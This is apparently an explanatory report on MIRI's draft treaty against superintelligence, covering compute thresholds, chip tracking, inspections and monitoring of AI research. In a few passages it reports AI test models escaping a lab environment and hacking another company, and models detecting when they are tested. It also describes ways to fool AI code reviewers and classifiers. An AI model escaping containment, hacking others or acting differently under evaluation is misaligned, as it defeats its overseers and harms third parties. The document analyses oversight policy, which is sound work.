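The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues settle for FLOP limits because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Size of run | Initial training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
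| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

*Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training. It includes all further training of models older than the agreement.*

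MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats these thresholds. They are low by current standards, since developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues expected models of 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. The lower limit on post-training is for older models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

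The post-training limit also rules out most ways of splitting a large run. After a first run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a company couldn't lawfully do a second of the same size, because the second would count as post-training and be six times over the limit. But the draft sets its limits per run, so a company could argue that a hundred successive runs of just under 10²² FLOP were separate and needed no reports, even though they totaled nearly 10²⁴ FLOP. A final text would have to make clear that successive runs on one model are added together.

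### What a developer must hand over

Suppose a company in B wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the cap. Before the company starts, B must report the run to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the agency that would administer the agreement. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The CTB can also ask for any other documents about the run.

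Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the site. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist, and both must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or require changes. The CTB agrees in advance which small changes the company may make during training, and it must be told about each one. During the run, the CTB can ask for checkpoints, including the final trained model. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run or every run of the same type. It can also require tests of the finished model.

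This includes the raw code that B refused to show A at the start. By comparison, the EU asks companies to fill in a form with about 400 words on how they trained a model, even for a model a thousand times larger than the smallest in this band.

The band also starts low, at 10²² FLOP. A run of that size takes about 2,800 hours on one H100 and costs $7,000 at $2.50 an hour. Many university groups could afford that, and each would need signatures from representatives of two governments. The CTB could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine, either by presuming approval for runs within the band or by allowing supervised runs above the cap.

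An earlier, less demanding version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders. It required developers to report runs in this band but not to wait for signatures. A developer could go ahead if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, although the agency could extend that deadline. According to the annotations, this balances the benefits of training against the need to prevent dangerous models. The November draft doesn't allow a run to go ahead just because the agency hasn't replied.

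### Why monitor lawful runs?

The main reason is algorithmic progress. The draft restricts research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue anyway. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a job that needed 16 H100 chips at signing would need about five after one year, two after two years, less than one after three and a fifth of one after four. By MIRI's figures, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so after four years some people could do the job at home.

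The CTB could test models trained with a known number of FLOP to measure how fast this was happening, then lower the thresholds. If waiting posed a security risk, its Director-General could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree. A and B's fixed cap has no such procedure.

The whitelist is also meant to expose forbidden research. In an essay on cheating, MIRI explains that the list would initially include all major known methods, so an unlisted technique in a company's code would be evidence that somebody had been doing restricted work. A secret programme could still invent a method on a few chips, but it couldn't test the method in a run above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips without inspectors seeing it.

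The same essay cites early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments. Monitoring the middle band would therefore reveal many new methods only when someone scaled them up, perhaps long after they were invented.

To track progress, the CTB would need only test scores and a reliable FLOP total. It would need access to the code only for the whitelist check, which MIRI expects inspectors could probably automate. A program that checked the code and returned only yes or no would reveal much less than having two foreign inspectors read it, though people would still have to settle unclear cases.

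A leading company's best methods are often unpublished, so they wouldn't be on the whitelist of known techniques. The company would have to disclose them to get them approved, or stop using them in any training run above 10²² FLOP.

### Sixteen chips

Any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a declared facility. Chips would count as one group if they are in the same place, have very fast links between them, or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

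Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the training bands. In FP8, a coarse number format, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 50 percent utilisation, 16 of them perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

Dividing 10²² by this gives about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. (The five years given earlier for 16 chips assumed a slower format and 40 percent utilisation.)

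| H100s | 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 10²⁴ FLOP (cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |

*Time to reach each threshold in FP8 at 50 percent utilisation.*

Two years is long enough to discourage most people from breaking the main cap on unmonitored chips. The post-training limit is weaker, since someone with 16 chips and a published model could exceed it in eleven weeks. Inspectors have to approve a run before it starts because, as the last row shows, an order to pause could easily come too late at a large data centre.

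Small groups of chips could also work together. Ten groups of 16 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days. The draft would count them as one cluster and require its owners to declare it, but monitors would first have to find out that the groups were connected. The MIRI essay gives a guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents that would escape monitoring altogether, and predicts that the number will fall as chips wear out. Ten thousand in one place could exceed the cap in little more than a day, though that is also about the smallest site that satellites can find with any confidence.

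One early critic thought the 16-chip limit too strict and suggested allowing about 64, because 16 H100s at 50 percent utilisation in a slower number format would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest known training run, of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reply was that the draft caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, 500 times less than that run. This is consistent, but it means that the 16-chip limit is justified only if the 10²⁴ FLOP cap is.

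### Tracking chips from factory to scrapyard

Each party would have 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and give the CTB a register of them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. The party would have to update it at least every 90 days.

It must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the CTB has to approve the move and may send inspectors to watch. Broken chips count as working until the CTB certifies their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report a working chip as broken and use it elsewhere.

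Monitoring of new AI chips would begin when factories make their processors and fast memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. MIRI suggests cameras and spot checks, in which inspectors count parts at several stages and confirm that the manufacturer has disposed of defective ones. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two governments could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no party could stockpile them and then withdraw.

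This is feasible because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, produces. Taiwan would be unlikely to sign as a state, but it already accepts IAEA inspections under a separate arrangement with the agency and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for this treaty.

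Counting chips exposes less than reading code, but inspectors who know how many chips were defective can work out a factory's yield, the share of its chips that work. Yield is one of the chip industry's most closely guarded figures.

### Protections for secrets

CTB staff would look at training data under supervision, with a log of what they opened and a ban on copying. They could work at the developer's site but could not take data or storage devices away. These rules matter because training data may include medical records, bank details or classified material.

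They protect data better than they protect training methods, because an inspector can memorise a method but not a large data set. The draft puts an American and a Chinese specialist in the room each time.

Data centres that matter for national security could have lighter rules, with more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues point out that armed forces and intelligence agencies may own large clusters that have nothing to do with AI. They also admit that unequal treatment could look unfair and weaken the agreement. A more serious problem is that a government planning a secret run would choose a site where foreign inspectors had the least access. The automatic methods would have to be good enough to replace the inspectors, but most of them still need years of development.

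### The duty to withhold nothing

Article X of the draft requires the CTB to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The CTB may not filter or withhold any of it. Scher and colleagues believe each government will insist on doing its own analysis.

This duty to share partly conflicts with the protections. If inspectors read code at the developer's site and leave it there, the CTB may have nothing to pass on except their notes. But the CTB can also demand checkpoints. Suppose a British company gives it a finished model. Article X would require the CTB to send the model to Washington and Beijing, but Article XIII gives parties no access to models they didn't train unless the owner agrees. The text doesn't settle which article prevails, though a lawyer could argue that the specific rule about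 models overrides the general one about sharing.

The same conflict affects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The CTB must protect whistleblowers' identities, but if an engineer in Shanghai sent it a report, Beijing would be entitled to see that report because it is information the CTB has received. An American agency that told the CTB about a suspected Chinese site would in effect be telling China as well. Agencies would probably keep their best information to themselves, and the CTB would lose one of its main sources.

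Members other than the United States and China would get a worse deal. A French company would have to show its code to American and Chinese inspectors, but France would not have an equal right to information about American and Chinese training runs.

The earlier draft had the opposite rule. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency would share nothing about declared runs unless it found a violation, and would then give every party enough information to judge for itself. That draft provided for a strong central agency, whereas the later one relies mainly on American and Chinese verification.

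The earlier rule protects secrets much better, but it requires the US and China to trust an agency's word that the other is complying. A compromise seems possible, in which the CTB passes on every register, FLOP total and test result but leaves code, data and models with the developer unless there is evidence of a violation. This would remove most of the contradictions and still give both governments something to analyse. The compromise wouldn't cover informants, who would need an explicit exception.

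### Challenge inspections and the veto

Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site if there was credible information about dangerous AI work. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is enough time to erase files, but it would be hard to get thousands of chips past the searches.

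The draft's approval rule is a problem because it would let the United States and China each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and those two countries would at first be its only members. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. In the If Anyone Builds It version, a majority of a 15-member council could approve an inspection.

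China could veto an inspection but not an attack. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the other's facilities as a last resort, and the council reviews the action afterwards. An accused state might admit inspectors to avoid an attack. But if it refused, the accuser would have to choose between doing very little and using force, with less evidence than an inspection would have provided. A better rule would let inspections proceed unless both members objected.

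No party would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. The limit would protect the host from harassment while allowing enough inspections to investigate a few good tips. But if inspectors were checking large electricity users one by one, a list of 200 suspicious sites would take ten years. Visits during the initial search for chips seem not to count toward the limit, so it would matter most in later years.

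### Objections and replies

MIRI responds to the concern about espionage by arguing that governments would accept even fairly invasive checks if they understood the danger, and would pay for better ones if the first proved inadequate. The essay calls this "verification at gunpoint". Coe and Vaynman's model gives this argument some support. In the model, a government that feared superintelligence would gain less by cheating or by exploiting its rival's secrets, so a bargain would be easier to reach. But both governments would have to share the fear, and in September 2026 President Trump was promising to encourage superintelligence. Even a frightened government would worry that a leaked training method might help its rival break out of the agreement.

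The register also creates a military risk, because each side would learn from it exactly where the other's chips were. The drafts treat this as an advantage. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, and that Israel and the United States attacked both sites in June 2025. The prospect of such an attack may deter cheating, but it also gives a state a reason to leave some chips off the register.

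The draft would concentrate AI hardware in places that governments control and let officials monitor training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers for authoritarian ends. They argue that the danger is greater without an agreement, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. They also note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts some research. They suggest narrow powers, international control and transparency as safeguards.

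The comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It also leaves out what a government could do with these powers at home. An official who approves every run above 10²² FLOP could refuse one because its owner was a political opponent, and the draft gives the developer no appeal. Daley's warning about lawful data also applies, since years of reports would give officials a detailed history of who had trained what.

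Under the draft treaty, owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are and continue to run existing models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could offer compensation or cheap electricity. These measures would help AI developers much less than companies that use AI, because developers could no longer train anything near the current frontier. Scher and colleagues hope that the research limits would do little damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

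The treaty's drafters reject waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They argue that once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how people train models, which would be more intrusive.

Some researchers who also want to slow AI down would prefer to let AI development continue under close supervision. They argue that a long halt would hold back safety research, which benefits from experiments on capable models. They also say that similar arrangements often collapsed in their war games. Defenders of the draft reply that the governing body could approve more training once researchers had a strong case that it was safe.

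Even supporters worry about what a cheater might achieve while everyone else halts development. A MIRI essay discusses a closely supervised "shadow" project that would use only as many chips as a secret programme might have, to see how far such a programme could get. This would produce better data on capabilities than inspecting lawful runs, but it would also deliberately create the capabilities that the agreement is supposed to prevent. The essay takes no firm position on the idea.

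In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the November draft came out, Scher (2025) acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify, particularly where monitors had to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. The draft avoids some of this difficulty by assuming that existing models can't do much to advance AI research. Its authors thought this was probably true as of August 2025, and they warned that monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited.

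A year later, AI systems were doing about a quarter of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with little supervision. If that is typical of leading companies, an agreement signed now would leave such systems running in monitored data centres, where they could work on better algorithms without any training run that had to be reported. To detect this, monitors would need to know what people were asking the models to do. Monitoring those requests would expose the work of ordinary customers as well as developers, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably.

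MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and that each begin tracking its own chips. They would then notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential reports every year. The reports would cover the most important systems' capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but not the models' weights or algorithms.

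## Monitoring researchers and algorithms to verify limits on research

State B refused to show A its leading company's research code and staff list, arguing that their agreement limited only large training runs. B could not make that argument if the agreement also limited research. A few people could do the banned research with a whiteboard and a small computer, and it would look much like the lawful work of thousands of others. To detect it, A would have to monitor people and ideas as well as chips.

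Articles VIII to X of the MIRI draft treaty would limit AI research. A fixed FLOP cap weakens every year as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have some warning that the cap was failing if gains were steady, but they might have none before a jump like that.

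### What Article VIII would restrict

The November 2025 text restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways to spread training across unmonitored sites or evade the FLOP thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The limits cover chip research partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, remains allowed as long as it doesn't advance general AI abilities.

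The earlier version of *Article VIII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader than the November text. It restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A student testing one of those other kinds on a laptop would be doing restricted research. Under the November text, the student's work would count only if it materially advanced AI toward superintelligence. The narrower wording protects many more researchers, but monitors would have to judge how important an idea might become before anyone had tested it.

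A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would classify restricted research as either prohibited or "controlled", meaning it could continue under monitoring. The division could change these definitions later. Members would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban covers all of these activities so that nobody can evade it by splitting a project between countries, for instance by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

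The draft also covers accidental discoveries. Suppose a weather researcher in B finds a change that halves the computation needed to train any large model. Article IX requires B to have a secure channel for reporting such discoveries and to share the reports with the division. Officials from every member state could then learn of a method that the agreement is meant to suppress. It would be safer for B to report only that someone had made a discovery and roughly how much computation it saved, and to keep the method itself under seal.

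### How little hardware a new algorithm needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in the initial training of two families of open models, Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments had used and how fast the hardware was. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations set at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2.

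The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. At 40 percent utilisation, a single H100 could repeat them all in 28 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation, because they rearranged existing calculations without changing the results. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test. For example, ZeRO, a method for sharing a model's memory between chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

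Half of these innovations needed only eight H100s, and the MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 outside monitored sites. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight. Monitoring chips would therefore miss much of what researchers do, which is the main argument for monitoring the researchers themselves.

Barnett's figures could be too low, because published papers leave out failed experiments, which also use chips. They could also be too high, because the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. The study excludes closed models and post-training. It also found that the hardware behind new innovations was getting about twice as powerful each year, a trend that would bring the median to around 1,000 H100s by 2028. Researchers working under a ban would probably look instead for ideas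 that take less computing power to test. However, Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team would eventually need a larger test, which monitors would have a better chance of noticing.

### Who works in an "adjacent area"?

Article IX extends monitoring to researchers who used to work on restricted topics and to those "presently working in adjacent areas", whose work is lawful by definition. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, while each researcher's own government watches for misconduct. Monitors could also track where the researchers work. Auditors from the two countries could work full-time in high-risk organisations, such as former AI developers.

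Of these methods, checking employment requires the least information from each person, perhaps only an employer's name and a job title. It would show A whether B's experts had moved to a little-known institute. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work. An organisation that pays scientists knows where they are, so a grant programme could collect much of the same information with their consent.

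The number of people affected depends on what "adjacent" means.

| Group | Rough size | Interviewers needed | Honest people wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key people in frontier AI | 300 | 2 | 15 |
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 | 25 | 250 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 3,500 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |

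*Sizes follow the estimates of Scher and colleagues, who put the first group in the hundreds and the last in the millions or tens of millions. The other columns assume one interview per person a year, 200 interviews a year per interviewer, and wrongful suspicion of 5 percent of honest people.*

The estimate of 5,000 starts from the contributor lists for six leading models, which add up to 2,708 names, and allows for companies that don't publish such lists. The estimate for the smallest group is closer to a guess. The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

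Monitoring larger groups changes the kind of intrusion as well as the amount. A few hundred key people could negotiate terms, receive compensation and have bodyguards if they needed them. Most of the 5,000 work for a few companies that already screen their staff. The conference group includes students and professors, many of whom work on subjects like medical imaging and never agreed to security checks. For the chip industry, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies rather than individuals. Nobody could interview ten million people every year, so monitoring the largest group would mean mass surveillance of their computers and messages.

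Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of people who matter, including many academics. It would be better to start with the company researchers and add others only when there is evidence about a particular project. Monitors would miss some capable outsiders, but interviewing 65,000 more people would be a very expensive way to look for them.

### Reports, interviews and lie detectors

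Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Eight target secret projects, twelve target declared organisations that might do restricted research, five target the use of declared chips, and three aim to keep algorithms, data and capable models from spreading. Some of the mechanisms are preventive, such as teaching researchers the rules. The table compares seven that would collect information.

| Mechanism | What monitors collect | From whom | Sensitivity |
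|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower channels | Reports of suspected violations | Volunteers | Low for employers, very high for the informant |
| Interviews | Answers about recent work | Current and former researchers | Moderate if both sides agree on the questions |
| AI-assisted code review | Code, experiment logs and research documents | Declared organisations | Very high if people read them, much lower if only a program does |
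| Pre-registration | Plans for future research | Declared organisations and researchers | High |
| Employee-monitoring software | Activity on work devices | Staff of declared organisations | Very high, for personal as well as commercial reasons |
| Classifiers on model use | Questions, answers and use of tools | Everyone who uses a monitored model | Very high |
| Tests for unexplained gains | Models' test scores | AI developers | Fairly low, if testers can't copy the model |

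*Seven of the mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. The sensitivity ratings are rough judgements.*

Scher lists whistleblowing first among the ways to detect secret projects. Under Article X of the draft treaty, anyone with credible information, including suppliers and public officials, could report a violation, even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Members could not dismiss, prosecute or threaten informants or their families, and a government that did so would itself violate the agreement. Members would also offer asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

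Asylum is the most important of these protections, because an informant can hardly rely on B's government to enforce a ban on retaliation if that government is running the secret project. Scher also suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such payments as bribing their citizens to defect.

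Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that an engineer could recognise a false one. Employees would also meet the monitors regularly in person. If everyone attends these meetings, attendance doesn't identify an informant.

Monitors could ask a researcher a short list of agreed questions in an interview, such as whether she has worked on new training methods since the ban began or knows of anyone who has. She could answer these without describing any lawful project. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could both begin within a year. But an official from the researcher's own government may be in the interview room, a problem inspectors also faced in Iraq. The official could protect her from foreign recruiters, but she would be unlikely to report a secret state project with the official there.

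Scher lists better lie detection as a possible aid. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but Scher concedes that scientists haven't established that these tests are reliable for screening. He argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But a 5 percent error rate among conference-goers would put 3,500 honest people under suspicion, as the population table shows. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse. That seems right, since a government could use a reliable one to test its citizens' political loyalty.

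### Code, plans and work computers

For declared organisations, Scher ranks AI-assisted code review highest. A company would run all its code through an AI system, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents too. The system would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as a file containing a new training algorithm. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory, unlike a human's, can be wiped afterwards.

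Monitors would need to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody could trick the reviewing AI or train it to overlook violations. Scher and Thiergart rate AI review of sensitive material as moderately feasible and one to four years away.

Pre-registration would require researchers to submit their plans before starting work, much as doctors do for clinical trials. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations and to make it harder for cheaters to plead ignorance. The effects of research are hard to predict, so a plan may look harmless and still lead to a forbidden result. Plans are also valuable to rivals because they reveal which ideas a laboratory thinks are worth trying. A related check is review before publication, which would require many computer scientists to stop developing their code in public.

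Employee-monitoring software records what people do on their work devices, such as which files they open and copy. Many companies and secret government offices already use it on their own staff, but under the agreement outside inspectors would oversee it. The software could also pick up medical appointments, complaints about a manager or plans to form a union. Scher suggests that high-risk researchers might also have to work in secure rooms without their phones. Staff at a weapons laboratory accept such conditions when they take the job, but a university that imposed them would probably lose many of its researchers.

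Companies could start with a much cheaper measure. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no restricted research is under way or planned, much as American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts. These statements would reveal almost no secrets. They wouldn't stop a determined state from cheating, but more people would have to lie, and each of them could later become a whistleblower.

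### Monitoring what models do

Classifiers would scan users' questions to an AI system, its answers and its use of other software, and flag anything that looked like restricted research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect prohibited uses. Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to extend them to AI research but hard to prove to outsiders that they covered every model. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so almost all relevant clusters would need classifiers. Users can also disguise their requests.

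Monitoring what people ask chatbots would affect far more people than interviews would. A student who asks why her training code is slow may look a lot like someone doing restricted research. An alternative is to let chips run only approved models, which wouldn't require anyone to read the questions. But nobody can yet reliably show that a model is incapable of AI research, so the list of approved models might be very short or include some that can do it.

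Testing models exposes less about people than monitoring researchers does. If neither training runs nor algorithms are supposed to improve, new models shouldn't get much better. Suppose B declares a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the resulting model performs as well as one that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began. B has made its training four times as efficient, and A can ask how it did so.

Even a clear gain in test scores wouldn't prove a violation, because researchers can't predict scores well from the computation and data used. A new way of prompting can also raise an old model's scores without any restricted research, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Monitors also can't test a model that B keeps secret. Still, the tests would be a good place to start, because they give monitors a reason to investigate one laboratory instead of all of them.

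### When AI systems do the research

Leading companies are working to automate their research, but people are still important to it. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Scher also argues that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Monitors could record every step an AI system takes in its research, and the system has no family that a government could threaten.

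This advantage is real for systems that work only on a company's own research, but not for those that also serve customers.

AI systems are also much easier to hide than human experts. Anyone with the files can copy them, and smaller models run on home computers. As AI systems replace staff, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheating government could remove this training, but the people who removed it could then report the violation. So could the people still needed to build data centres and manage projects, if they knew about it.

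Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Today a secret project needs both chips and experts, so monitors can find it by looking for either. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Tracking chips and protecting model weights would then matter more than interviewing researchers.

Scher therefore also considers ways to prevent anyone from building such models. For example, an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. These rules would have worked better before companies built the models they now use for research.

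### Free speech and academic freedom

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, would cover academic AI research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government classified a method as secret and stopped someone from publishing it, that would be a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. When the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the test was whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country.

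The outcome of a court challenge would be uncertain. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. A federal court agreed that his source code was speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. By analogy, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions only a machine can use. If they are right, American law would make it easier to limit trained models than the algorithms used to train them.

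In the other case, from 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so higher courts never ruled on it. The judge had evidence of what hydrogen bombs can do, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher could not point to any comparable demonstration for AI. AI agents have since broken into other organisations' computers, but a court would probably not consider that irreparable damage to the nation.

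The government would have a stronger case for regulating what researchers do than what they publish. Mark and Scher cite a case in which a court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech. In 2010 the Supreme Court also upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful subjects such as law. That ruling may help defend the MIRI draft's ban on teaching prohibited research, but it concerned training for named groups, while the draft would forbid teaching the material to anyone.

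Courts can accept a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and if the government has to justify each refusal. Pre-registration might need all of these. Definitions that an international committee can change would make clear standards difficult, and the draft provides no appeal to a court. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a revised version of the analysis, Mark (2025) says that free-speech protection "does not foreclose regulation". MIRI, which supervised the project, calls it a starting point for future work.

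### Repression and automated review

Constitutional limits would protect researchers only in countries whose courts enforce them. Elsewhere, an official who decides which work is "adjacent" could put a political critic's laboratory under monitoring and say the treaty required it. A register of researchers could also help a hostile government choose whom to recruit or kill, and scientists in Iran have already been targeted and killed. Scher acknowledges that governments could use several of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and regards whistleblower programmes as one of the safer options.

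A ban might achieve a lot without widespread monitoring. Scher informally guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to at most 12 percent. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it depends on people believing they might be caught. It also doesn't apply to a secret state project, whose staff would have their government's permission, but surveillance of ordinary academics wouldn't do much to find such a project either.

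Scher's main answer to the privacy objection is automated review that reports only violations and calls in people when necessary. How much privacy this protects depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose 5,000 researchers each submit four pieces of code a day, which is five million in a working year. If the system wrongly flags one in 10,000, people would have to examine 500 pieces of lawful code a year. Researchers with the most original ideas would probably trigger the most false alarms, so human reviewers would see a disproportionate share of the most valuable code.

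Even a correct alarm can reveal too much, because if A learns only that a company in B has found a new training algorithm, A may start looking for it too. To limit this, B's own regulator could examine each alarm first and pass on only those it couldn't explain, while A's inspectors checked a random sample of the rest under managed access. If they sampled one in ten, they would see about 50 pieces of lawful code a year instead of 500. However, if B's regulator were covering up a single violation, the inspectors would have a 90% chance of missing it.

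## Whole-Lab Inspection: inspectors inside AI companies

If B's regulator decides which alarms A's inspectors see, a single cover-up will probably succeed. The broadest proposal for monitoring an AI agreement avoids this by putting foreign inspectors inside the companies. Choussat and Khoja (2026) call it Whole-Lab Inspection in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and credit the basic idea to its director, Dan Hendrycks. The online magazine AI Frontiers published their article on 5 August 2026, eight days after employees of leading AI companies released their letter on pacing automated AI development.

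### What the employees asked for

In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked the government to back work across countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, that AI systems might then improve too fast for anyone to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. A week earlier, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company.

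The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A little under half of them worked at Anthropic, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

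The signatories asked for tools, not an immediate slowdown. They left open who would do the monitoring, which records monitors could see, and whether a limit should apply to computation, research methods or the abilities of finished models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several signatories whose aims differed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

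The Institute for Progress calls "pacing" vague and suggests a definition. Governments would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encourage any company that crossed one to move chips and staff to safety research, new applications or serving customers. Even this fairly mild version would require monitors to know what a company was using its chips for, which they couldn't learn by counting the chips.

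### An inspector's working day

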